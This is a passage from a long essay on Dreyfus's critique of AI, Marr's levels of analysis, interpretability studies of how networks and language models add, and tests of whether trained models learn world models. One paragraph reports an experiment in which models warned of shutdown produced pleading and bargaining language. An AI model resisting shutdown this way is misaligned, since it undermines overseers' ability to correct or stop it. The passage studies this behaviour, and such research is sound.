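Brooks's approach stalled on the hard tasks. In 1990 he listed problems he needed to solve soon, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviors work together and how to build new ones automatically. Some tasks also required representations. His robot Toto needed a map to reach places it couldn't currently sense, and it built one by assigning a behavior to each landmark and linking the behaviors for neighboring landmarks. Brooks had no objection, and *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes him as saying that he had always allowed partial models of the world.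 Even so, Toto's map is some evidence for Marr's view that flexibility requires description. Years later Brooks told Spinney, for *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, that robots had become pretty good at navigation, but that he was still hoping for a six-year-old's dexterity and a toddler's ability to recognize objects.

The approach did very well commercially. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), Brooks credited it with more than 20 million robots in people's homes and with a method for controlling characters that two thirds of video games then used. He also rated it weak at handling symbols and at making new plans when circumstances change. People complained to him that they had expected superintelligent robots and got vacuum cleaners. A robot vacuum cleaner encounters far more variety than SHRDLU did, but it can ignore nearly all of that variety and still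 clean a floor.

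## Did machines that learn escape Dreyfus's objections?

Brooks's group wrote its robots' behaviors by hand. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write down what people know, the step Dreyfus had attacked for twenty years. The network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, a learning rule adjusts these strengths to reduce the difference between the network's output for each example and the right answer.

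Frank Rosenblatt built early networks of this kind, called perceptrons, in the 1950s. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that the simplest ones could not practically do certain tasks, such as telling whether the number of dots in a picture is odd or even. The proofs did not cover networks with more layers, but by 1970 AI researchers had almost entirely abandoned the approach. In their 1988 essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus blamed this partly on a philosophical prejudice against anything that couldn't be broken down into elements and rules.

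Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus welcomed the revival of neural networks in the 1980s because a network doesn't need a theory of its subject. Geoffrey Hinton had trained one on family relationships without giving it information about generations or nationalities. Some of its units came to respond roughly to these features, but most responded to nothing recognizable. One could invent a name for the set of patterns each unit detects, but the brothers denied that such names would describe the structure of the subject, because training the network on one more fact might change those sets.

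### What counts as the same type?

The brothers still expected networks to have trouble with common sense. A network is useful only if it generalizes, treating new examples of a type as it learned to treat the old ones. But there can be more than one reasonable view of what counts as the same type. Intelligence tests ask people to continue sequences such as 1, 2, 4. Someone who doubles each number will say 8, while someone who adds 1, then 2, then 3 will say 7. If a network gives an answer we didn't expect, we can say it failed to generalize, or it learned a different rule from the one we had in mind.

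A designer can rule out odd answers by building a network that can learn only certain kinds of rule. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that such a network would merely display the designer's intelligence and would lack the common sense to adapt to a new context. They suggested that a network might need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections to generalize as people do. To learn from its own experience, it would also have to share "our needs, desires, and emotions" and have a humanlike body that could be injured.

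Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992) that networks trained on the same cases can agree on all of them and still differ completely on new ones. Human experts usually agree even though they learn from different cases. The brothers attributed this to the similar lessons in rules that experts begin with, which leave their brains fairly similar before they learn from experience. They saw no theoretical reason why networks couldn't master isolated domains such as chess, where human needs and social habits hardly matter.

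Their argument shows that examples alone never determine a rule, so something else has to narrow the choice, but it doesn't show that only a human body and human needs can narrow it far enough. More examples help, since a fourth number in the sequence would eliminate one of the two rules. A bias toward simple rules also helps, and a network might have that bias without having a body.

### The network that learned the weather

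Dreyfus's favorite illustration became one of the best-known stories in AI. In it, the army trains a network, in the early days of the perceptron, to recognize tanks partly hidden in the woods. The network does well, even on pictures it hasn't seen before, but fails completely on new pictures taken later in the same woods. Someone then notices that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day. The network had learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them.

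The tank experiment probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which contradict one another on almost every detail. In some, the tanks appear on the cloudy day. In Minsky's version, a laboratory developed two rolls of film differently. One man remembers a version about pigeons, which he heard in 1984. No version leads back to a report of the experiment. The Dreyfus brothers called the story a "legend" in their 1992 article, but Dreyfus told it as fact in his book of the same year.

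The story may have begun with real research. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall designed a layered network to find tanks in aerial photographs. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on such a network and suggested from the audience that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. No evidence has turned up that he was right. Kanal wrote that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports.

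Kanal and Randall's group also described a way of processing photographs that removes overall brightness by comparing each point with its surroundings. A point with a brightness of 60 among neighbors at 50 stands out by 10. If sunshine adds 40 to all of them, the point still stands out by 10. Shadows have edges, so a network could still have used them, but the lighting in the photographs seems to have been similar.

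Programs do learn accidental features of their training pictures. The article cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who used an older learning method, not neural networks, to train programs on one collection of photographs and then tested them on others. One program's accuracy at recognizing cars fell from 57 to 36 percent on photographs from outside its training collection. This is a large drop, but the program had still learned something about cars.

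Even if the tank story were true, it would be poor evidence that a network needs a human body. The army could have solved the problem by photographing both tanks and empty woods in both kinds of weather. Programmers now often brighten and darken training pictures at random so that brightness is no longer a useful clue. Dreyfus could reply that a person still has to realize that the weather doesn't matter, which is the relevance problem again. But with pictures from enough different people, places and cameras, nobody has to think of every such coincidence in advance.

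### Why Heideggerian AI failed

Dreyfus's 2007 paper "Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian" reviewed programs inspired by Heidegger. Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It identified things by their current role in the game, for example as "the bee that is chasing the penguin". Dreyfus objected that the programmers had fixed the roles and the responses beforehand, and that the program learned nothing. He thought Brooks's robots avoided the relevance problem in a similar way, by responding only to a few fixed features of their surroundings.

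Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of how rabbits recognize smells. Freeman recorded electrical activity in the part of the rabbit's brain that handles smell. He reported that the pattern for a smell depended on what it had come to mean to the animal, and that learning a new smell changed the patterns for the old ones. On Dreyfus's reading, a rabbit's past experience and present hunger shape how its brain responds, so a carrot stands out as food without the rabbit having to search stored facts about carrots for the relevant ones.

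Dreyfus argued that a humanlike learning machine would require a model of our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, detailed enough for things to matter to the machine as they matter to us. Language models are a good test of this claim because their builders modeled none of these things.

### How attention weighs context

Engineers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "bat", whose vector may at first include features of both sports equipment and animals. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the vector may lose the animal features.

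The mechanism that does this is called attention. From each token's vector, the model calculates three others: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query stands for the kind of information that would help to interpret the token, the key for the kind of information the token can supply, and the value for the information itself. To update "bat", the model compares its query with the key of each token *j*, which gives a score *s*ⱼ. It then turns the scores into weights:

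*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

Here *s*ⱼ is the product of the query and the key, divided by a constant that depends on their length. The weights add up to 1. Suppose only three earlier words count, and "baseball" scores 3, "dropped" 1 and "his" 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The model adds up the three values in these proportions and uses the result to change the vector for "bat".

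Training sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values, so no programmer has to specify that "baseball" matters to "bat". The model makes many such comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned standard of relevance, and repeats the process through many layers.

This answers Dreyfus's circle argument, because the model doesn't have to settle either the context or the relevant features first. Each layer roughly adjusts all the tokens, and the next layer starts from the adjusted versions. This works much like Waltz's filter, but without a hand-made catalogue. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) defends much of Dreyfus's philosophy but grants that attention can find what is relevant without an endless series of rules.

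Attention partly avoids the relevance problem, however, because standard attention examines everything in the text. For 1,000 tokens, comparing each with itself and all the earlier ones takes 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 comparisons, which a computer can easily make. A program can therefore examine everything in a text of limited length, although Dreyfus had assumed that a program could never examine all the features of a situation.

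But what the model learned about baseball in training is spread across its connections, not contained in the text, and the model doesn't search through it fact by fact. In this respect, the model is more like Freeman's rabbit than like Cyc.

### Tests of common sense

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test based on Winograd's sentence about the city councilmen. In each question, changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58 percent right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 a language model with extra training on similar questions had reached 90 percent, close to human performance.

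The researchers who achieved this suspected that such models relied partly on words that often occur together, so they built a larger test, WinoGrande, and filtered out many of the questions that could be answered from word associations. The best model scored 79 percent on it in 2019, compared with 94 percent for people. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent in 2023. Current models can also answer Dreyfus's questions about whether the waitress wore clothes and walked forward.

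Other tests are about what someone believes. In one, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She should believe that it contains chocolate. As Keller and Eisenmann report, Tomer Ullman changed the story in 2023 so that the bag was transparent, and showed that GPT-3.5 could solve the original puzzle but fail the new one. This is the kind of mistake Dreyfus looked for, because hardly any person would make it.

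In 2025 another group found that many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out what transparency implies. The models could apparently keep track of beliefs but had failed to use a fact about seeing. A model may also solve published puzzles from memory, having read the answers. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new ones, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. On a separate set of new questions, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these failures are weak evidence of what models get wrong in 2026.

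SimpleBench, a test from 2024, uses questions that ordinary people find easier than language models do. One describes someone putting ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg fries in it. It gives enough figures to calculate how many cubes went in during the third minute, then asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of that minute. The answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot pan, and the difficulty is noticing that the arithmetic is irrelevant. Models improved quickly on the test. The best one scored about 42 percent in late 2024, and a year later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76 percent, compared with 84 percent for a small group of people.

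### Learning the background from text

Dreyfus's 1965 forecast that digital computers would not handle ordinary language was wrong, since language models, which run on digital computers, can handle it. His reason for the forecast has held up better, because the programs that succeeded did not need anyone to write common sense down as rules.

The brothers later claimed that a network must share our needs and body to generalize as we do. This also looks wrong for a wide range of conversation. People with bodies and needs wrote the text that language models are trained on, and it contains countless examples of what they treat as similar, relevant or odd. Human raters then mark which of a model's answers they prefer, and further training makes such answers more common. Children also learn much of their sense of what is appropriate from other people, so the brothers could not easily dismiss the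 model because it gets its own from its trainers, as they might have objected. Lenat's example of Madeleine supports the same point.

A common objection is that a system trained to predict the next word can't have acquired anything as complicated as understanding. Keller and Eisenmann answer with an analogy to evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. They also reject the idea that a mind either has an ability at the human level or lacks it altogether. These replies answer two bad arguments well, but they don't prove that language models understand.

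Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), argued that AI had not fully disproved Dreyfus. They thought current systems came close to showing the abilities he had denied them, but "in an almost imposter-type way", by predicting the right response without knowing what they were doing. If they are right, it should be possible to say how an impostor would act differently from a system that did know what it was doing.

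### Does anything matter to a language model?

Shakeri's answer relies on what Heidegger called care. People know their time is limited by death, so their choices matter to them. A model's attention mechanism calculates which words are relevant, but on this view nothing is at stake for the model. Shakeri calls the difference "not a capability gap to be closed with better algorithms". Taken strictly, this means no test of what a model can do would reveal the difference.

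Yet Shakeri also uses the lack of care to explain observable failures. A hospital algorithm meant to cut costs denies treatment to expensive patients, and a recommendation program meant to hold people's attention promotes outrage. According to Shakeri, such systems can't ask whether they should pursue these goals. But neither program can discuss its goal. Chatbots can, and they often object to goals that users give them. Shakeri could reply that they object only because of their training and that the objection means nothing to them. The inability to question a goal would then no longer be observable.

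Shakeri describes patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate endlessly over simple choices because nothing matters to them. In people, then, a loss of care affects behavior. If a model without care can choose promptly and sensibly, something else must play the same role. Shakeri accepts this, writing that a machine can simulate the function of emotion without its substance. Dreyfus could not have accepted it so easily, because he thought things had to matter to a machine before it could find what was relevant.

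Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, make more definite predictions. They argue that a language model relates words only to other words and has no lived sense of time, mood or the use of things. Its errors should therefore cluster where people rely on these. They give examples from GPT-4:

- **Use of things:** A man who has forgotten his umbrella reaches for sunscreen, knowing that the forecast is for heavy rain.
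- **Mood:** A woman alone in a dark room, listening to the rain, wonders whether she has paid the gas bill and decides to watch a comedy special.
- **Historical setting:** A boy growing up in East Berlin during the Cold War learns early that capitalism is the best path forward.

Only the sunscreen answer is clearly a mistake. People do think about gas bills when it rains, and some East Berliners did prefer capitalism. Single answers from an old model also can't show that errors cluster on questions that depend on mood or practical experience. Showing that would require comparing the error rate on those questions with the rate on equally hard questions that don't depend on either.

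Ackermann and Emanuilov call their predictions falsifiable, but they also protect them from contrary evidence. They note that newer models are less likely to describe Aristotle learning from Galileo, but attribute this to extra training and search tools that they say hide the underlying flaw. They would ideally test models without these additions, which would be a fair test of the basic design but would not show what a finished system lacks. They also write that a model must always continue and can never decline to answer, but a model can decline by continuing with "I don't know".

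Ackermann and Emanuilov's experiment on shutdown suggests a better test. They warned twelve models of imminent shutdown, with ten trials under each condition. When they put a fictional history of reasoning before the message, ten of the twelve used more self-preservation language, such as pleading or bargaining. When told that they had no self, goals or continuity, most models used less. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that the models were recombining human talk about survival.

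If nothing matters to a model, its apparent concerns should change easily with the wording of the prompt. Real concerns should stay much the same, just as a person who is told she has no self will still step out of the way of a car, and the model should act on them even when this makes its task harder. The shutdown results fit the view that nothing matters to the models, but they are weak evidence, because the scoring was automatic and covered only what the models wrote. Training might also give a model steady concerns. Shakeri could still deny that these amounted to care, since the model would not be mortal, but that denial would no longer support Dreyfus's prediction that a machine without human needs could not tell what is relevant.

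## Do Marr's levels apply to systems that were trained and not written?

The designers of a neural network choose its structure, its training examples and the score that training should improve. Training then produces the method, so a network can perform very well even though nobody can say how it works. Marr had a category for something like this, the Type 2 theory, in which the interaction of many processes is its own simplest description. He suggested that protein folding might need such a theory.

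### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. In a sense, biologists already knew what the chain computes. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme can regain its shape by itself, which suggested that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape and that the chain settles into the shape with the lowest energy. But knowing this doesn't tell you how to find that shape, just as knowing that the goal of chess is to capture the king doesn't tell you how to win. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes to compare.

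In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom. The network had learned from about 170,000 known structures, and nobody can restate what it learned as a short theory. People trust it because its predictions turn out right, which is how Marr thought a Type 2 solution had to be justified.

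AlphaFold doesn't prove that protein folding lacks a Type 1 theory, since, as Marr warned, failing to find one never shows that none exists. AlphaFold also relies on a piece of theory, because it uses the sequences of related proteins from other species as well as the protein's own. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably neighbors. Marr looked for facts about the world of this kind, and this one helps explain why AlphaFold does worse on proteins with few known relatives. AlphaFold also predicts only the final shape, and biologists learn little from it about how the chain reaches that shape.

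### Watching a chip play Donkey Kong

Researchers can record every number inside a network while it works, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much complete records would help. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood at every level. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the chip and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate all of them. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as an animal's behaviors and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the simulated chip.

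Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games and not others because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add two bits, that one game needs while starting up and another doesn't. It would therefore be a mistake to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor, even if only Donkey Kong needed it to start.

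The other methods had similar trouble. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five of these that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct connection with brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly detected that the chip's registers, small stores for numbers, affect its accumulator, where results collect. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that reduced all the activity to six signals did better, since some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But no method revealed what engineering students learn, which is that the chip repeatedly fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, using parts such as adders that are made of simpler parts.

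The test was somewhat unfair. Jonas and Kording call their own use of the methods naive, and they simulated only the start of each game. The chip also plays Donkey Kong because of a program stored outside it, which no study of its transistors could have explained. Still, the result supports Marr's complaint about studying only neurons. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would tell us more if the chip repeated a single mathematical operation, and that someone who understood binary numbers might be able to find an adder by looking for one. Researchers have since studied trained networks in much the same way, often using networks trained to add.

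### Adding on a dial

Addition was Marr's example of a task with a clear theory. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, on a version of addition in which the numbers wrap around, just as 8 + 6 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Their version used the numbers 0 to 112 and wrapped back to 0 after 112. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

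The network learned to place each number on several dials. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, or 37 after subtracting 113. On one dial, each number is 14/113 of a full turn past the previous one, so 100 is at 1,400/113 turns, or 44/113 after dropping the 12 whole turns. Likewise, 50 is at 22/113. Adding the two angles gives 66/113, and the only number at that position is 37.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on the dial, and it combines them by a rule from trigonometry:

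cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

For 100, the cosine is −0.77 and the sine is 0.64; for 50, they are 0.34 and 0.94. The rule gives −0.77 × 0.34 − 0.64 × 0.94 = −0.86, which is the cosine of 66/113 of a turn. A similar rule gives the sine.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total on the dial. The right answer, 37, scores 1, but 29 is right next to it on this dial and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five dials, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts of 113. On the second dial, 29 is almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 29 scores about 1.4.

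Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five dials made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five dials reduced its already small error by 70 percent. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports similar results for small models trained on sums in several artificial languages.

For the first 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network only memorized the answers. It built the dials between then and about pass 9,400, while its results on new sums stayed poor. It then discarded the memorized answers, and its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100 percent. Its accuracy on the training sums had been nearly perfect since early on, so those results could not have shown whether it had learned a method or only memorized the answers.

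Other researchers later found similar small networks that average the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. They called this method the "pizza" and the earlier one the "clock". McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each dial narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network picks the one that fits best on all the dials. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail we include in the description, and Marr gave no rule for deciding how much to include.

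### How language models add

It was unclear whether any of this applied to large language models, which learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that four of these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as the first number being even. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the answers that fit its feature, and 158 ends up with the highest score. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one kind, accuracy on the relevant problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. A reader's review of Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes similar "lookup table" features, including one that responds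 to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favors answers ending in 5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, including two of the same four, and found something closer to the clock. The models represent numbers as if on a spiral staircase, with larger numbers higher up. One version of the staircase makes a full turn every 10 steps, so 3, 13 and 23 are directly above one another. Other versions turn every 2, 5 or 100 steps.

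To test whether the models use these staircases, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, a model from 2021, a sum with one number changed. They then replaced its internal representation of that number with a staircase position calculated for the original number. At the point in the network where this worked best, it raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 on average. Inserting the model's own representation of the original number raised the score by 8.3, and a polynomial formula with as many terms as the staircase raised it by only 3.1. The staircase therefore captures most of what the model uses to add. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model combines two positions into a third, so their trigonometric account of that step remains a hypothesis.

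In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provided the most direct test of whether the small network's method carries over. They asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month comes six months after August, which works like addition on a 12-hour clock. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have rotated August halfway around.

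The evidence comes from moving the model's internal state from one question to another. When Feucht and colleagues moved the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the state from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model never answered with a month, and more than 60 percent of the time it gave the expected total or sometimes that total plus 100. The model often gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but even when the state came from a question it had answered wrongly, the transfer produced the right total (30 in this example) 63 percent of the time. This means that in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

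Most of the computation happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons form groups that behave like dials. One group finds the total's position on a dial of ten, another finds it on a dial of five, and two neurons distinguish odd totals from even ones. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, calls this an efficient and elegant reuse of machinery in *a geometric calculator*.

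Llama therefore uses dials, as the small network did, but doesn't fit them to the task in the same way. It uses decimal dials even for months, weekdays and hours. Llama also contains a circle of months, but as with the chip's brightness transistors, finding a pattern inside a system doesn't show that the system uses it for the task in question.

These results also reduce the conflict with the bag of heuristics. A neuron that responds to even totals is a simple rule of thumb on its own and part of a dial when considered with its partner. The two accounts still differ on how neatly the parts fit together. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and they regard the dials as only part of the mechanism.

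Longer sums require carrying. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs the carry into each column before it has written the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two columns add up to 151, which is 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal states vary smoothly with this amount, 1.51, instead of jumping from one whole number to the next. They argue that the model estimates the amount with some error and then rounds it down. If so, most of its mistakes should occur when the amount is close to a whole number, and the mistakes they observed fit this pattern. The carrying rule taught in school uses only whole numbers, so it is not prone to these rounding mistakes.

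All these models are small by 2026 standards, and Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism they describe may exist only in the model they studied.

### Is the training goal a computational theory?

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose studying language models at all three of Marr's levels. At the top level, they start from the training goal, because people chose it and understand it well. A system that learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. In tests they cite, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. It decoded simple ciphers correctly 51 percent of the time when the message was a likely sentence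 and 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. Marr had said that people doing mental arithmetic must be doing something well that isn't arithmetic, and on Ku and colleagues' account, what GPT-4 does well when it counts is predict likely text.

At the algorithmic level, they borrow methods from psychology. Models that describe pictures sometimes attach the color of one object to the shape of another, as people do when they take in many things at once. This suggests that the models represent color and shape separately and process several objects in parallel. At the implementation level, they recommend experiments like those on Llama. They acknowledge that networks blur the line between these two levels.

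The top level is the hardest part of the proposal to defend, because the training goal doesn't determine what a model computes. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on addition. When long numbers were split into several tokens, the models had to do addition that wraps around at 1,000, and dials appeared. When each number was a single token, several strategies would work, and whether dials appeared depended on the procedure that adjusted the network's connections.

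Marr could accept this, since he expected one computation to have many possible algorithms. He had also remarked in 1977 that the machine's constraints begin to shape a solution once someone tries to implement it. Nanda's network is a harder case for Ku and colleagues. Its training goal never changed, but after 1,400 passes it had only memorized sums, and after 14,000 it could add. The two stages differ in *what* the network computes for new sums, which is a question for Marr's top level.

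The goal of predicting the next token is also too general to explain much about a particular ability, since it covers sums, recipes and legal advice. Like the goal of capturing the king in chess, it defines success without showing how to achieve it. For a language model's addition, the most useful computational theory is still the theory of addition, together with a reason why a text predictor would learn it. One such reason is that most printed sums are correct. The training goal then helps explain where the model falls short of that theory, as with 29 and 30.

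*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), another recent proposal, offers a scheme for judging whether AI systems are conscious. It equates Marr's top level, the computational level, with behavior, meaning which inputs lead to which outputs. This leaves out why those outputs are the right ones, the question Marr had in mind when he insisted on replacing behavior with computation.

### When is a toy network a good miniworld?

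Marr approved of a miniworld if it isolated a module. Random-dot stereograms did this because people see depth in them with the same eyes and brains they use to see trees. Nanda's network was never part of a language model, so it is less like a stereogram than like the network Marr and Poggio built in 1976 to propose how another system might do the same task. Typing a plain sum into Llama is the equivalent of showing a person a stereogram, because it simplifies the task without changing the system.

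We can still learn about a large model from a toy network if two conditions hold. The first is that the large model has a part that does the same job more or less separately. Llama comes close to this, since it uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. *Assign and Add* (2026) found similar reuse in a small network, which seems to add 3 and 4 with the same circuit whether they appear as numbers or as the values of variables.

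Second, whatever led the toy network to its method must also apply to the large one. Nanda's network was trained only on numbers that wrap around at 113, so dials that fit 113 were useful to it. Llama learned from text full of decimal numbers, and it could answer questions about months by adding one conversion to an adder it already had. A toy network that learned decimal addition first and months later might have been a better guide to Llama's method. We can check the first condition with experiments on the large model, but it's hard to be sure of the second beforehand because nobody knows everything that shapes a method during training.

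Toy networks allow something closer to Marr's theorems. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add whole numbers and verified its entire method, including rare cases, until it had no known way to fail. Marr's stereo theorem was about surfaces, so it applies to any system that follows the two matching rules, whereas this check applies to one network. Quirke and colleagues propose reusing verified circuits in other models, but a larger model would still have to recognize that a question about August calls for addition.

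## What does success in games, puzzles and simulators show today?

SHRDLU worked only on its table of blocks, so nobody could measure how well it did elsewhere. Researchers can now train a network in one setting, test it in another and compare the scores. Some of these experiments support the inference from success in a small setting to success in a larger one, and others count against it.

### Orbits without gravity

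In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predict where a planet will be, but they don't explain why it goes there, and they are no help with a falling apple. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation covers both:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

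In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions of the suns and planets at regular intervals, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data, scoring above 0.9999 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

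They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet, using the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depends on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. Three of the five leave out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

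This test is harsher than it looks. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network could not easily have worked out the masses from the paths, while the comparison model was given them. But the missing masses can't fully explain the network's errors. A planet's mass stays the same as it orbits and only its distance from the star changes, so a network that relied on Newton's law should at least have got the rise and fall of the force right.

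Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. A network trained on records of games chose a legal move about 90 percent of the time, which suggests that it keeps track of the board. When they trained such a network further to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The network had recovered enough of the board to determine which moves were legal.

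They also tested this more formally by giving every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, training the network on a few labelled games, and looking at how it labelled the rest. If the network bases its labels on the board, two games that lead to the same board should get the same label, and games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. A perfect score on each measure is 1. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, against 0.71 for an untrained transformer, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, against 0.84 for the untrained one. Training did improve other kinds of network on the first measure. Networks with better overall scores were also better at learning something new about the board, such as which side had more pieces.

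*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure with orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned which bins were close together, but too roughly to calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead. They also added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors.

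The new network also failed to find Newton's law, but it did find Kepler's. Given 100 past positions, its internal states encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (a fit of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, it encoded the force better than the ellipse, and the fit for the force rose to 0.999.

Newton's laws can be used to predict a planet's next position from its last two. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units that make the sun's pull there equal to 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). If nothing pulled on it, it would repeat its last step and arrive at (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 toward the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle. A network given only two positions must compute the pull or something equivalent to it,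 while a network given a hundred can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, and they chose the limit of two positions because Newton's law needs no more. They looked for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested what the network would do with a new task, and a network can contain a quantity without using it. The network with the long memory predicted orbits better, so anyone choosing between the two networks by their predictions would have chosen the Keplerian one.

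### A hole in the best Go programs

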